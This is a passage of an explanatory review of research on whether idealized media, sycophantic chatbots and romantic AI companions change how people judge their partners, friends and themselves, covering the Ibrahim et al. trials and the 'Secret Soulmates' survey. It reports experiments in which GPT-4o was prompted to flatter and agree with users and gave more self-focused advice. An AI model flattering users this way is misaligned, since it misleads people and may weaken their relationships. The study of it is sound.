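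Few experiments have used anything other than centrefolds. In one small study, some people gave up pornography for three weeks and others gave up their favourite food. Those who gave up pornography reported more commitment to their partners afterwards. This is some evidence of a causal effect, but they may well have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

If pornography does cause some dissatisfaction, it may not do so by raising expectations. A researcher who has written for In-Mind tested this in two samples of men. Those who watched more pornography had a stronger preference for the kind of sex it shows, but this preference was unrelated to how satisfied they were. How often they masturbated better explained the link between pornography and dissatisfaction. This resembles the weak results for ideal partners in general, since people can want something without holding its absence against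 their partner. However, the study measured what the men preferred, not what they had come to expect.

People sometimes notice effects of their partner's pornography use. In a large survey of people who used pornography or whose partner did, 17.1% of women felt pressure to do things their partner had seen online, and 9.2% felt pornography had made their partner more critical of their body. Only a little over 1% of men reported either. About two thirds of the women and three quarters of the men said pornography had not harmed their relationship. Surveys of companion users could also question their partners, who may notice that the users have become harder to please before the users do.

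The circumstances of use also seem to matter. In another study by one of In-Mind's authors, pornography use was associated with dissatisfaction only among men who lacked emotional intimacy with their partner. In a survey of 1,291 unmarried people described by Slate, the small differences between users and non-users mostly disappeared when users watched with their partner. Secrecy, shame and quarrels could each produce a correlation between pornography and unhappiness, even if nobody compared their partner with an actress. AI companions raise the same problem, because a marriage might suffer if one spouse regards the other's chatbot as an affair, whether or not the user thinks less of their spouse.

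### Do romantic stories raise expectations?

Pornography mostly idealizes bodies and sex, but romantic films also idealize how partners treat each other, which makes them more similar to AI companions. Much of the research on romantic films draws on cultivation theory, the idea that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to believe the real world resembles it.

Segrin and Nabi (2002), in *Does Television Viewing Cultivate Unrealistic Expectations About Marriage?*, surveyed 285 students who had never married. Students who watched more romantic programmes had more idealistic expectations of marriage, while those who watched more television overall had less idealistic ones. If television shapes these beliefs, then what people watch matters more than how long they watch. But people who already idealize marriage probably also choose more romantic programmes, and the survey could not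 separate this from an effect of the programmes themselves.

Osborn (2012), in *When TV and Marriage Meet*, used interdependence theory to survey about 390 married people. Those who believed more strongly in television's portrayals of romance were less committed to their marriages and thought better of their alternatives. A rise in the comparison level for alternatives would produce this pattern, but so would people in disappointing marriages taking comfort in the belief that love is better elsewhere.

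These surveys suggest that the main concern is viewers who take a fictional romance as a guide to real life. People who enjoy *Pretty Woman* but find it absurd have little reason to judge their husbands by it. Similarly, the main concern with AI companions is probably users who take them as a guide to real relationships.

### Attachments to celebrities and characters

A parasocial relationship is a felt bond with a figure who does not know you, such as a singer or a character in a novel. Some of these bonds are romantic, and a teenager in love with a pop star can imagine a partner who is never tired or unkind. The contrast hypothesis predicts that real boyfriends will seem worse by comparison. But a crush might also let someone rehearse feelings safely before acting on them, and surveys that link crushes with later disappointment can't easily show whether a dissatisfied temperament led to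 the crush.

One experiment on self-evaluation points towards assimilation. *Parasocial Relationships and Self-Discrepancies* (Derrick, Gabriel and Tippin, 2008) found that people with low self-esteem saw themselves as closer to their ideal after thinking about their favourite celebrity, but people with high self-esteem did not. The researchers suggested that because a celebrity can't reject them, people who fear rejection can safely feel close to one and take on some of the celebrity's qualities. The celebrities were not necessarily crushes, so the finding is better evidence about admiration than about romance.

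A companion can't easily reject anyone either. If the same process applies, a shy user who admires a companion's kindness might feel kinder rather than inadequate beside it.

### How idealized images affect self-evaluation

Images of attractive strangers seem to make people feel worse about their own looks, at least briefly. *The Effect of Romantic Relationships on the Evaluation of the Attractiveness of One's Own Face* describes an early experiment in which women rated themselves lower after seeing attractive women than after seeing unattractive ones. According to *Douglas Kenrick*, a profile of the psychologist, his follow-up studies found that women who saw photographs of attractive women felt worse about their own value as a mate.

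*The Effect of Experimental Presentation of Thin Media Images on Body Satisfaction* (Groesz, Levine and Murnen, 2002) pooled 25 studies and found that people felt worse about their bodies after seeing images of thin models than after seeing heavier models or objects, by about 0.31 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison Targets* (McComb, Vanman and Tobin, 2023) found similar effects in social media experiments. People who saw others better off than themselves scored 0.24 standard deviations lower on self-evaluation and mood overall than people who saw less impressive posts or neutral material. The effect was 0.31 for body image and 0.21 for self-esteem.

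These effects are small, and the true effects may be smaller. Journals have tended to prefer positive results, and a small study can get one only by overestimating the effect, as the centrefold study may have done. Averaging the published studies does not remove this bias if studies without positive results went unpublished. As in the older comparison research, some control groups were shown people who were worse off, which can inflate the figures. Most of these experiments measure feelings within minutes, so they provide little evidence about how someone feels after a year on Instagram.

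The effects also differ between people. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Ferguson, 2013) reviewed 204 studies and concluded that images of thin women affect some viewers but not most. Effects on men were negligible, and the women most affected were those who already disliked their bodies.

Media research gives somewhat better support for a small, brief effect on how people judge themselves than for an effect on how they judge a partner. There are several reasons to think AI companions don't work like magazines, but if they did, we would expect them to make some users feel slightly inadequate and have little effect on most marriages.

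### How is a companion different from a film?

The most important difference between idealized media and a companion is that a companion responds to the user. A woman who tells a companion about her day receives the tender listening that she would only see another woman receive in a romantic film. People base their comparison level, the standard they expect a relationship to meet, partly on how they were treated in past relationships, so a companion should raise expectations of friends and partners more than a film does. The media experiments mostly tested the effects of looks, and a centrefold doesn't interact with the viewer.

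A companion also gives its user attention, which should have opposite effects on how users judge their relationships and how they judge themselves. It should strengthen the effect on relationships, because the attention is really available. Kenrick thought centrefolds made men feel they had better options, although those women were not available to them. A companion is available to talk, so it is a more realistic alternative to an evening with an irritable husband, even if it can't share the practical responsibilities of a marriage. For self-evaluation, attention should weaken contrast and might reverse it, because a companion often tells its user that she is thoughtful, brave and right, which a model in a magazine can't do. The research on thin models is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a chatbot's praise, though it may still apply to users who compare their own bodies with a beautiful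 avatar.

Adaptation should also make the effect on partners stronger, because a film is the same for everyone while a companion can learn that a particular user hates advice and likes to talk about her sister. It is uncertain how much stronger the effect would be. In the worldwide study by Eastwick and colleagues, people judged someone only modestly more favourably when that person matched their particular ideals. Adaptation may also be gradual, so the companion never seems far above what the user is used to. That would favour assimilation over contrast, although her expectations could still rise over time.

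The effect should be weaker for AI companions if users think of them as a separate category from people. Viewers could easily compare the women in *Charlie's Angels* and *Playboy* with other women. Fictional characters aren't real people either, but they show human behaviour, and a viewer can believe that someone like them exists.

Longer exposure could weaken or strengthen the effect, depending on the mechanism. Kenrick's participants looked at 16 pictures and McLean's watched half an hour of film, whereas people may talk to a companion every day for a year. If contrast is a brief distortion of perception, as the speed-dating results suggest, it should fade between conversations and weaken with experience. But if users learn from each attentive reply what being listened to is like, their expectations could rise with use. A one-session experiment with centrefolds could miss this completely,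 so Balzarini's null results are better evidence against lasting harm from briefly seeing idealized images than against harm from long-term use of a companion.

Long exposure also gives users time to notice faults, which should weaken the effect. Film editors cut dull and awkward moments, and viewers never have to interact with the characters. A companion may forget the name of a user's sister, misunderstand a joke or hurt the user's feelings, like the Replika that told its user it wanted a week or two away. Users who notice these faults may be less likely to idealize it.

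Finally, a partner can get better at what an AI companion does well. A man can do little about looking worse than a film star, but if Maya tells Tom that she would like him to ask more questions and offer fewer solutions, he can try. This should reduce any lasting harm to their relationship. If she takes her troubles to the chatbot instead, Tom may never find out what she would like him to do differently.

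## Does talking to an agreeable AI change how people see their friends and family?

The experiments on idealized media used films and centrefolds, which cannot respond to viewers, so they could not test whether being listened to changes what people expect of their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with chatbots in five studies between January and April 2026. They recruited 3,075 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants held 12,766 conversations with AI. The researchers preregistered every study, recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data, so they could not quietly pick the most favourable result afterwards.

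Research has found that a chatbot's agreement has a clear effect on how people see the chatbot. The effect on how they see their friends and family is smaller and much less certain.

### How one model became three chatbots

The researchers made the sycophantic chatbot by giving GPT-4o a system prompt, hidden instructions to agree with the user and support their views. The neutral chatbot's prompt didn't tell it whose side to take, and it offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The challenging chatbot had the same prompt as the neutral one, plus a hidden exchange, placed before the conversation began, in which a user seemed to ask for criticism of flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. To check that the chatbots behaved as intended, the researchers ran benchmark tests, had a language model grade a sample of the conversations, and asked participants in the longest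 study how much their chatbot had validated or challenged them.

Almost every result below compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one. If the researchers had used a challenging chatbot as the baseline, they could not have told whether a difference came from agreement or from the absence of criticism. But the second pass that stripped validation from the neutral chatbot's drafts may have removed sentences like "That must have been exhausting," which validate a feeling without taking a side, along with real agreement. The neutral chatbot may therefore have been a little colder, although both chatbots had the same instructions on tone. If so, warmth explains some of the apparent effect of agreement.

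The sycophantic chatbot was probably also more agreeable than the ones most people use. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, both instructed to be more sycophantic, with other models that had no such instruction. The two instructed models scored higher on both agreement and flattery than all the others. Ibrahim and colleagues used their own prompt, but an ordinary assistant, which leans towards agreement without being told to, presumably falls between their neutral and sycophantic versions, and its effects probably do too.

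### What people want from friends, and what the chatbot gives them

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. The researchers randomly assigned them to imagine discussing it with either someone close to them or an AI chatbot, and asked how important it would be to receive four kinds of support: emotional support (understanding and care), esteem support (validation and recognition of their strengths), information (practical advice and new perspectives) and certainty (confidence about what to do next). In the second study, 391 people discussed a situation with the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot and rated how much of each kind of support it gave them.

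| Kind of support | Wanted more from a person than from AI (d) | Sycophantic chatbot gave more than the neutral one (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem support | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

People look to friends and family mainly for care and validation. A chatbot provides more of both when it agrees with them, but it does not seem any more informative.

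The largest figure in the right-hand column, for how validated people felt, is the least surprising because the researchers told the chatbot to validate them. The result for emotional support is more interesting because the definition of care doesn't require agreement. People may feel cared for when someone takes their side, or editing may have made the neutral chatbot less warm.

The second study also did not compare the chatbot with a friend. It shows that an agreeable chatbot seems more caring than a neutral one, but not that it seems as caring as a sister.

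In the study where 500 people tried all three chatbot styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Neither the topic they discussed nor the order in which they tried the chatbots made a significant difference to their choice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say that their chosen chatbot gave the most objective advice. The chatbots were labelled only as Models A, B and C, so people who chose the sycophantic one were choosing a pleasant conversation, and they might have valued its agreement less if they had known that it agreed with everyone.

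Just over 45% preferred one of the other two chatbots. In the three-week trial, researchers assigned people to a chatbot at random, so the results are averages that include many people who would have abandoned a sycophantic chatbot if they could. Outside the laboratory, people who like agreement can look for more of it, and the trial can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot affects them more or less than other people.

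### Does the next conversation with a friend look harder?

In the third study, 592 people named the person they would normally consult about a problem, such as a friend, partner or relative. They then discussed the problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot and predicted how talking to that person about it would go.

Participants who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make the person understand them (d = 0.18, p = 0.03). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.27, p = 0.002). Both effects are significant by the conventional threshold of p < 0.05, but the first is small.

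Contrast could explain this result, since a friend who asks awkward questions may feel like hard work after a chatbot that seemed to understand at once. But people who have just had a satisfying talk about a problem, with anybody, may also not feel like explaining it again. A woman who had spent an hour discussing a problem with her sister might expect it to be tiring to tell her mother about it too, and we wouldn't conclude that the sister had made other people less appealing to her. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no group that talked to a supportive human first.

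The study also measured only predictions. None of the participants went on to have the conversation, and a friend who already knows Dana might need less explanation than the participant expected.

Both effects were somewhat larger when the chosen person was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner. For friends and relatives, d was 0.21 for effort and 0.29 for having talked enough. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophantic AI may compete differently with different relationships, but these figures are weak evidence for that because they are so close to the overall ones. How close participants felt to the person made no significant difference to either effect.

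### Three weeks of agreement

The fourth study is the most informative because it lasted long enough that people's friendships could change. The analysis included 1,364 US adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. They were split into four groups of roughly 340, three that each used a different chatbot and one that used none. Chatbot users had four conversations a week for three weeks, each 7 to 20 turns long, on topics they picked from a list of 16. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. People in the group without a chatbot only answered questions at the start and end.

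The researchers named four main outcomes in advance: whether people would rather take a personal problem to the AI or to someone close to them, how well other people understood them, their intellectual humility (willingness to accept that they might be wrong), and whether they rated themselves above others. In the table, a positive number means the sycophantic group scored higher than the neutral group.

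| Outcome | Main outcome? | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards the AI for advice | Yes | 0.33 | 0.034* |
| Feeling understood by other people | Yes | −0.18 | 0.295 |
| Intellectual humility | Yes | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Yes | 0.09 | 0.263 |
| Rating oneself above specific people in one's life | Yes | 0.14 | 0.080 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | No | −0.26 | 0.022* |
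| Time spent with others | No | −0.05 | 0.719* |

*Adjusted for multiple comparisons.

Only one of the trial's four main outcomes changed significantly. People who used the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. This shift appeared early and persisted, so it doesn't seem to build up slowly with use. The trial measured only whom people said they would turn to.

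The result that attracted most attention was that people in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. That 0.19-point difference is equivalent to about one person in five answering one point lower and everyone else answering as before. Based on the p-value, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.45 standard deviations, which ranges from trivial to fairly important.

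The researchers had planned to examine social satisfaction, but as an exploratory outcome rather than one of their main tests. They measured many other outcomes in the same surveys and adjusted for multiple comparisons only within each family of hypotheses, so a single result at this level of significance could be a fluke. The third study did find an effect in the same direction with different people. But the p-values for expected effort, advice-seeking and satisfaction all lie between 0.02 and 0.04, and a replication could easily miss one of these effects.

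People felt about as well understood by others whichever chatbot they used. Of the null results, this is the hardest to reconcile with the theory, because we would expect this rating to fall if people had begun to measure their friends' listening against the chatbot's. The estimate was negative, and not much smaller than the effect on satisfaction, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

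People spent as much time with their friends and family as before but enjoyed it slightly less, which is why the researchers call the shift perceptual and not behavioural. Participants may still have talked less about their problems during that time, as the feeling of having "talked enough" in the third study would suggest, and a question about time would not show that.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found it more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who used the neutral one. Only the feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, and it grew in both groups, though less steeply in the neutral group. Neither chatbot remembered anything, so the increase can't have come from the chatbots learning about their users. Perhaps people learned to explain themselves to the chatbot or got used to it. A companion that remembers details of its user's life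 might produce a steeper rise, but this trial could not test that.

The researchers found no larger effects on the trial's main outcomes among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more initial trust in AI advice. This suggests that the change in advice-seeking is not confined to lonely or credulous people. The evidence is weaker for satisfaction, which was not a main outcome. Comparing subgroups also takes many more participants than detecting an overall effect, so the trial may have missed some differences.

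### Why would agreement make friends less satisfying?

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that sycophantic AI makes feeling understood effortless, and that this raises the standard users hold human relationships to (the "comparison level" in interdependence theory). Their evidence is a mediation analysis separate from the one on advice-seeking.

The researchers tested whether the drop in social satisfaction could be explained by the gap between how well people felt understood by humans and how well they felt understood by their AI. Humans were ahead by 0.56 points in the neutral group but by only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group (d = 0.52). People with a narrower gap also tended to be less satisfied with their social interactions. The indirect effect through the gap was 0.079 points, or 41% of the drop in satisfaction. After accounting for the gap, the rest of the drop was no longer statistically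 significant (p = 0.13). Feeling understood by the AI did not explain the drop on its own, and the researchers concluded that satisfaction fell because the AI came so close to making people feel as understood as the humans in their lives did.

This conclusion is stronger than the analysis supports. About 0.11 of the 0.19 points remains after allowing for the gap, and that remainder could be real even though it isn't statistically significant.

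The gap is also hard to interpret because it combines two ratings that may change for different reasons. A man having a bad month with his family may feel less understood by them, which narrows his gap, and less satisfied with his social life, though his chatbot caused neither. Bad months like this would create a link between the gap and satisfaction in every group. Meanwhile, the sycophantic chatbot narrows the gap by making people feel more understood by AI. Multiplying these two links can make the gap appear to explain the chatbot's effect on satisfaction, even if feeling understood by a chatbot doesn't affect how anyone feels about their family.

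Ibrahim and colleagues could reply that what matters under the theory is the difference between how understood people feel by the AI and by their friends. Some people rate everything highly, including their chatbot, their friends and their social lives. This habit would hide any harm from feeling understood by the AI, and subtracting one rating from the other removes its effect. A better test would include both ratings in the analysis separately. If the theory is right, among people who feel equally understood by their friends, those who feel more understood by the AI should be less satisfied. The researchers have published their data, so anyone can check this. Even that test, like any mediation analysis, could not establish cause.

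The chatbot might also have affected people's social lives by turning them against their friends. A woman whose chatbot keeps telling her she was right about a friend may come to think less of that friend, without expecting any more from friends in general. The researchers tested this in another preregistered study, in which 1,099 people discussed a conflict with the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one did not blame the other person more, and were no worse at seeing that person's point of view. This makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because the study covered one conversation and the trial covered twelve. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to consider their own role in a conflict.

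Another possibility is that people followed bad advice. Many of the topics involved arguably unwise plans. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice, and its users reported stronger intentions to act on it. A participant who dropped Dana with her chatbot's encouragement might be less satisfied with her social life three weeks later because she had lost a friend, even if her expectations hadn't changed. The conflict study can't test this explanation because it measured what people thought right after a conversation, not what they did later. Participants' time with others didn't change, which is slight evidence against the explanation, although quarrels can make that time less enjoyable without reducing it.

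If bad advice explains much of the drop, the effect of everyday use is probably smaller than the one measured in the trial. People also consult chatbots about sensible plans, such as apologizing or seeing a doctor, and encouraging those does little damage. Rising expectations would be a more general problem, because users could get used to being understood whether or not their plans were wise.

### Less satisfied than whom?

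In the trial, people with a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their friends than people with a neutral one. Because this difference was between two of the three AI conditions, it does not show that talking to AI in general makes people less satisfied with their friends. The psychology newsletter post Techno Sapiens' *New study*, for example, obscures this by attributing the lower satisfaction to "those in the AI condition".

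The answer to the broader question depends on how satisfied people would have been without a chatbot, which the article does not report. The three possibilities below use the real averages for the two chatbots and invented averages for the group with no chatbot.

| Average with no chatbot (invented) | Neutral chatbot (5.70) | Sycophantic chatbot (5.51) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.50 | Improved people's social lives | Made almost no difference |
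| 5.70 | Made no difference | Did some harm |
| 5.90 | Did some harm | Did about twice as much harm |

The researchers may not have a comparable figure for the group without a chatbot, because they asked about satisfaction during the trial and that group answered questions only at the start and end. They also report averages over the three weeks, not changes since the start, so the results don't show whether satisfaction fell in one group or rose in the other.

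The first row is plausible, since a neutral chatbot that suggests how things might look to Dana could help someone get on better with her. The researchers do report a comparison for general well-being. The three chatbots did not differ from one another, and people who used any of them did slightly better than people who used none. That result is only suggestive, and part of the benefit may come from thinking carefully about a problem twelve times, which the group without a chatbot had no reason to do. Still, it weakens the assumption that the neutral chatbot was harmful.

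*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT users became less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks. Most of them had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of an AI's agreeableness.

### Which prediction do the results favour?

A contrast effect, in which people judge friends and family against the chatbot, fits the results slightly better than other explanations. People who used the sycophantic chatbot expected a conversation with a confidant to take more effort and reported less satisfaction with their social interactions. However, none of these studies had people rate the same human behaviour with and without a chatbot for comparison. Satisfaction could have fallen because expectations rose or because friends behaved worse, perhaps because the user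 had started acting on selfish advice.

The studies found no sign of assimilation, in which people would see more of the chatbot's good listening in their friends. But they were poorly designed to detect it, because the neutral chatbot was also patient and attentive. People could have learned to appreciate good listening from either chatbot, so comparing the two would not reveal the effect.

The drop in satisfaction is evidence that people do not keep AI in a completely separate category from their friends, provided the drop is real and did not come from bad advice. If they kept the two separate, which chatbot they used should not have affected their friendships.

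People could become more willing to ask the AI for advice even if none of these explanations is true. A person can think as highly of her sister as ever and still find a chatbot to be a good second option, which would raise her comparison level for alternatives. This would also fit the finding that people spent as much time with others as before, since people can find an alternative attractive without using it often.

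The trial's self-evaluation measures test the effect of praise more than that of comparison. After three weeks, compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the agreeable one were not significantly more certain of their views, less humble, or more convinced that they were better than average. There was weak evidence (p = 0.080) that they rated themselves more favourably against specific people in their lives, which justifies a larger study but little more. If the effect is real, they may have come to think slightly better of themselves or slightly worse of those people, and the second would be another form of contrast.

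An AI's agreement can also make human company look better. Techno Sapiens describes asking ChatGPT about strength exercises and getting such gushing praise, including "Elite move", that it reminded the writer how much better real friends and family are. If some participants reacted like this, the drop among the others must have been larger than the average.

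## What happens when someone has both an AI companion and a human partner?

The trials of agreeable chatbots mostly concerned friends and family. An AI companion competes more directly with a romantic partner, because some people use AI companions for love and sex as well as for talking about their day. The research on couples is weaker because it consists of surveys and interviews. These can show that people with AI companions have less stable relationships, but they can't easily show whether the companions are the cause.

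Users describe very different experiences. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, a 23-year-old woman said that talking to her companion made her "less interested in talking to my boyfriend", though she didn't think this was a big problem. Another 23-year-old said her companion had slightly raised her standards, but spending time with real people too reminded her what they can realistically do. A 20-year-old thought she could now accept a loveless marriage arranged by her family, because her companion had already given her an ideal relationship. If she is right, the companion has lowered her expectations of a husband, whereas the usual worry is that companions raise users' expectations of partners.

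### Who counts as a regular user?

*Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey of people with both kinds of relationship. It covered 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. The survey company Qualtrics recruited them from its online panels, using quotas to match the country by sex, region and race. The quotas didn't make the sample typical in other ways. For example, about 15% of the final sample described themselves as mostly or completely homosexual, far more than in most national surveys.

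Participants rated how often they did various things with a romantic AI companion, on a four-point scale from "never" to "often". The researchers counted those who chose "often" as regular users. They believe, based on other surveys, that "often" means at least once a month, so regular users may include people who chat every night and people who chat every few weeks. 15% regularly chatted with an AI that acts like a committed partner, and another 34% had at least tried it. ChatGPT was the most common platform.

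Married people were more likely to be regular users of romantic chatbots (over 17%) than people who were dating. *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* (Dolan, 2025) describes an earlier survey of 2,969 adults by some of the same researchers, which also found more use among people in relationships than among single people. Loneliness from lacking a partner therefore can't be the main reason people use romantic chatbots, at least among those who answer these surveys.

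The 15% figure may be too high. Willoughby and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which 10% of 18- to 28-year-olds had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month, and the surveys of all adults found much lower rates of romantic use. Young people do use companions more, but careless answers can also make something rare look more common. If 3% of participants ticked "often" without reading the question, they would make up a fifth of the regular users. The researchers used attention checks and screened for bots, which should have removed some of these people but probably not all.

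### How secret are the secret soulmates?

Among regular users, 30% said their partner knew nothing about the companion, 11% said their partner was only somewhat aware of it, and 14% said mostly but not fully aware. So 55% of regular users, or roughly 8% of everyone surveyed, had hidden at least part of their use. Deseret News (2026) reported that 1 in 7 partnered young adults have a "secret and frequent romantic attachment" to a chatbot, but that figure includes users whose partners know all about it.

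*Secret Soulmates* also reports in its summary that 69% of users thought it important that their partner not learn the full extent of their use. In the body of the text, this figure covers only frequent users who were hiding something, so it is unsurprising that most of them felt this way.

Half of the regular users expected their partner to react well to learning about their AI companion. Those who hadn't told their partner everything were more pessimistic, with 52% expecting disapproval and 34% expecting harm to the relationship. Brian Willoughby, the lead author, told Deseret News that users tend not to think of using an AI companion as cheating but wouldn't want their partner to read the transcript, because it would read like cheating. About a third of all participants did consider it cheating, so secrecy or jealousy alone could damage a relationship.

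### Do users wish their partner were more like the AI?

Many people with both wish their partner were more like the AI, but *Secret Soulmates* gives two sets of figures. In the summary, 50% of "AI romantic companion users" wished their partner behaved more like the AI, and 56% wished their conversations with their partner were more like those with the AI. In the body, the figures for frequent users are 60% and 68%. The lower figures probably include people who had only experimented. However, the summary also reports that 68% of regular users found it easier to talk to the AI about their feelings than to real people, while the body gives 88% for what appears to be the same group, so at least one of those labels must be wrong. The 60% is the safer figure for frequent users because it roughly fits the separate results for men (63%) and women (53%).

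In this group, 62% of the men wished that their partner looked more like the AI, and 63% wished that she behaved more like it. Only 40% of the women wished for a change in looks. Appearance may therefore matter more to men with AI companions than the failed attempts to replicate the centrefold experiment suggest.

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* describes a 19-year-old man who compared people with his companion, Grok, a chatbot made by xAI. He treated Grok as "the perfect model" and said that this made other people's bad qualities easier to notice. He thought it helped him judge people better.

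Still, people's ideals only weakly influence how they judge actual partners, and plenty of people who have never used a chatbot wish their partner were a better listener. Willoughby and colleagues had no comparable figure for non-users, so their results can't show whether companions create these wishes. Users may have wanted a more attentive partner first and designed a companion to match.

### Users think the companion helps

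In *Secret Soulmates*, 68% of users agreed that their AI companion enhanced their human relationships, including about 76% of the men and 62% of the women. But 54% said that it at least sometimes replaced specific human relationships. Since these figures add up to 122%, at least a fifth of users must have said both. They may have meant that they now complained to the AI instead of a friend, which left more time to enjoy their partner's company.

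Some participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* described what they had learned from their AI companions. A 20-year-old woman realized through her chatbot that she should tell a boyfriend when he upsets her instead of waiting until she explodes. A 24-year-old man thought his companion had made him a better boyfriend for the future. A 21-year-old woman had become more patient when other people lashed out, but she also found it harder to comfort them because she was so used to receiving comfort.

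These users know things about their relationships that no questionnaire covers, and researchers shouldn't dismiss their opinion just because they enjoy the product. But they can't easily know how the relationship would have gone without the companion, and neither study asked their partners, who may see it differently. For example, a wife may notice only that her husband has stopped telling her things, even if he believes that confiding in an AI has made him calmer at home.

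### Does "46% less likely" mean what it seems to mean?

Willoughby and colleagues tested whether companion use goes with worse relationships by comparing the heaviest users with everyone else. The heaviest users were the 9% of participants, about 220 people, who often chatted with a romantic AI and often role-played romantically or sexually with one. Everyone else included occasional users and people who had never tried an AI companion. For each measure, the researchers separated participants whose relationship scored high from those whose relationship scored average or low. They adjusted for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance.

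| Share predicted to score high | Everyone else | Heaviest users | Change in probability | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 42.4% | 28.2% | −14.2 points | −46% |
| Communication | 82.4% | 73.9% | −8.5 points | −40% |
| Satisfaction | 49.3% | 56.9% | +7.6 points | +36% |

*Secret Soulmates* states that regular use lowered the "likelihood" of a stable relationship by 46%, but this is a fall in the odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The probability fell from 42.4% to 28.2%, a drop of 14 percentage points, or about a third, while the odds fell from 0.74 to 0.39. The gap between the two measures is wider for communication, where the odds fell by 40% but the probability fell by only about a tenth, from 82.4% to 73.9%.

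A third is still a large difference. With about 220 heavy users, chance could easily move their figure by six points either way, which isn't enough to explain a gap of 14. But the researchers did not adjust for how long couples had been together, whether they were married, or whether the user was depressed, all of which could affect stability. *Secret Soulmates* also links companion use to a greater likelihood of breaking up or divorcing, but the researchers questioned each person only once, so they could not observe later break-ups.

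Both publishers of *Secret Soulmates* have a declared interest in marriage. The Institute for Family Studies says its mission is to "strengthen marriage and family life", and the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University aims to fortify family, religion and constitutional government. That interest seems to have affected the wording more than the numbers. *Secret Soulmates* claims in one heading that secret soulmates "decrease the stability of real-life relationships", but acknowledges in the text below that the direction of the link is unclear. It also reports that heavy users were more satisfied with their relationships, which is awkward for its case.

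### Why would heavy users be more satisfied but less stable?

The satisfaction scale covered five aspects of the relationship, and heavy users were more satisfied with only one, physical intimacy. They also reported slightly more sex with their partner, and more masturbation and pornography use.

Willoughby and colleagues suggest that a user who turns to an AI after a quarrel, or for sex, feels better without having resolved anything with their partner. They suggest the relationship then seems fine for a while, until the user begins to long for someone who understands them as well as the AI seems to. They call this "fragile satisfaction". The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates*, by three of the same researchers, adds that the AI eases frustration during conflicts while subtly weakening the user's wish to stay in the relationship.

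The results don't fit this explanation very well. If the AI were soothing people after arguments, we would expect them to feel better about their relationship in general, not only about sex. A simpler possibility is that people with a strong interest in sex do more of everything sexual, including role-play with an AI. The researchers partly selected for this interest by defining the heaviest users as people who often role-play.

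Interdependence theory provides another explanation. If an AI companion raises a user's comparison level for alternatives (how good the options outside the relationship seem) without changing what they expect from a relationship, they will be as satisfied with their partner as before but more willing to leave. The survey found something close to this, but its results would fit equally well if people who were already somewhat inclined to leave were drawn to AI companions.

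Hakala (2026), who also worked on *Secret Soulmates*, analysed the same 2,431 people in her master's thesis at Brigham Young, *The Artificial Maintenance of Relationship Satisfaction*. She used a structural equation model, which estimates several links at once and can infer an underlying quality such as satisfaction from several imperfect survey questions, reducing the noise from any one of them. She again found that companion use went with lower relationship stability, but she found no significant direct link with satisfaction, except among people who perceived the AI as highly realistic.

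The stability result therefore held under a different method of analysis, but the satisfaction result did not, so it is weak support for a theory. The strength of the link with stability also varied with how realistic people found the AI, which suggests that companions matter differently to people who put them in a separate category from humans. The thesis isn't a replication, because it used the same answers from the same people. The survey was conducted only once, so a structural model can't establish which factor came first, and the arrows in the model represent the researcher's assumptions about cause and effect.

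### Is an AI as satisfying as a partner?

A companion would presumably have to be a fairly satisfying alternative to make a partner seem dispensable. *The Imitation of Intimacy* (Masterson, Ye and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 150 Americans, of whom 50 had an in-person partner, 50 a long-distance partner and 50 an intimate relationship with a chatbot. The long-distance group was included to separate the effect of a partner's physical presence from the effect of the partner being human. The questions were identical except for the words "chatbot" and "partner".

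Satisfaction did not differ significantly between people with chatbots, long-distance partners and in-person partners. However, this comparison adjusted for intimacy, which was lower with chatbots (5.70 out of 7) than with long-distance partners (6.16) or in-person partners (6.18). People who felt more intimacy were also considerably more satisfied. So the result means that people who felt equally close to a chatbot or a human were about equally satisfied. It does not show that chatbot users were as satisfied overall. The difference in intimacy was about half a standard deviation, and given how strongly intimacy predicted satisfaction, we would expect it to make chatbot users about 0.3 standard deviations less satisfied. With 50 people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of that size even without the adjustment.

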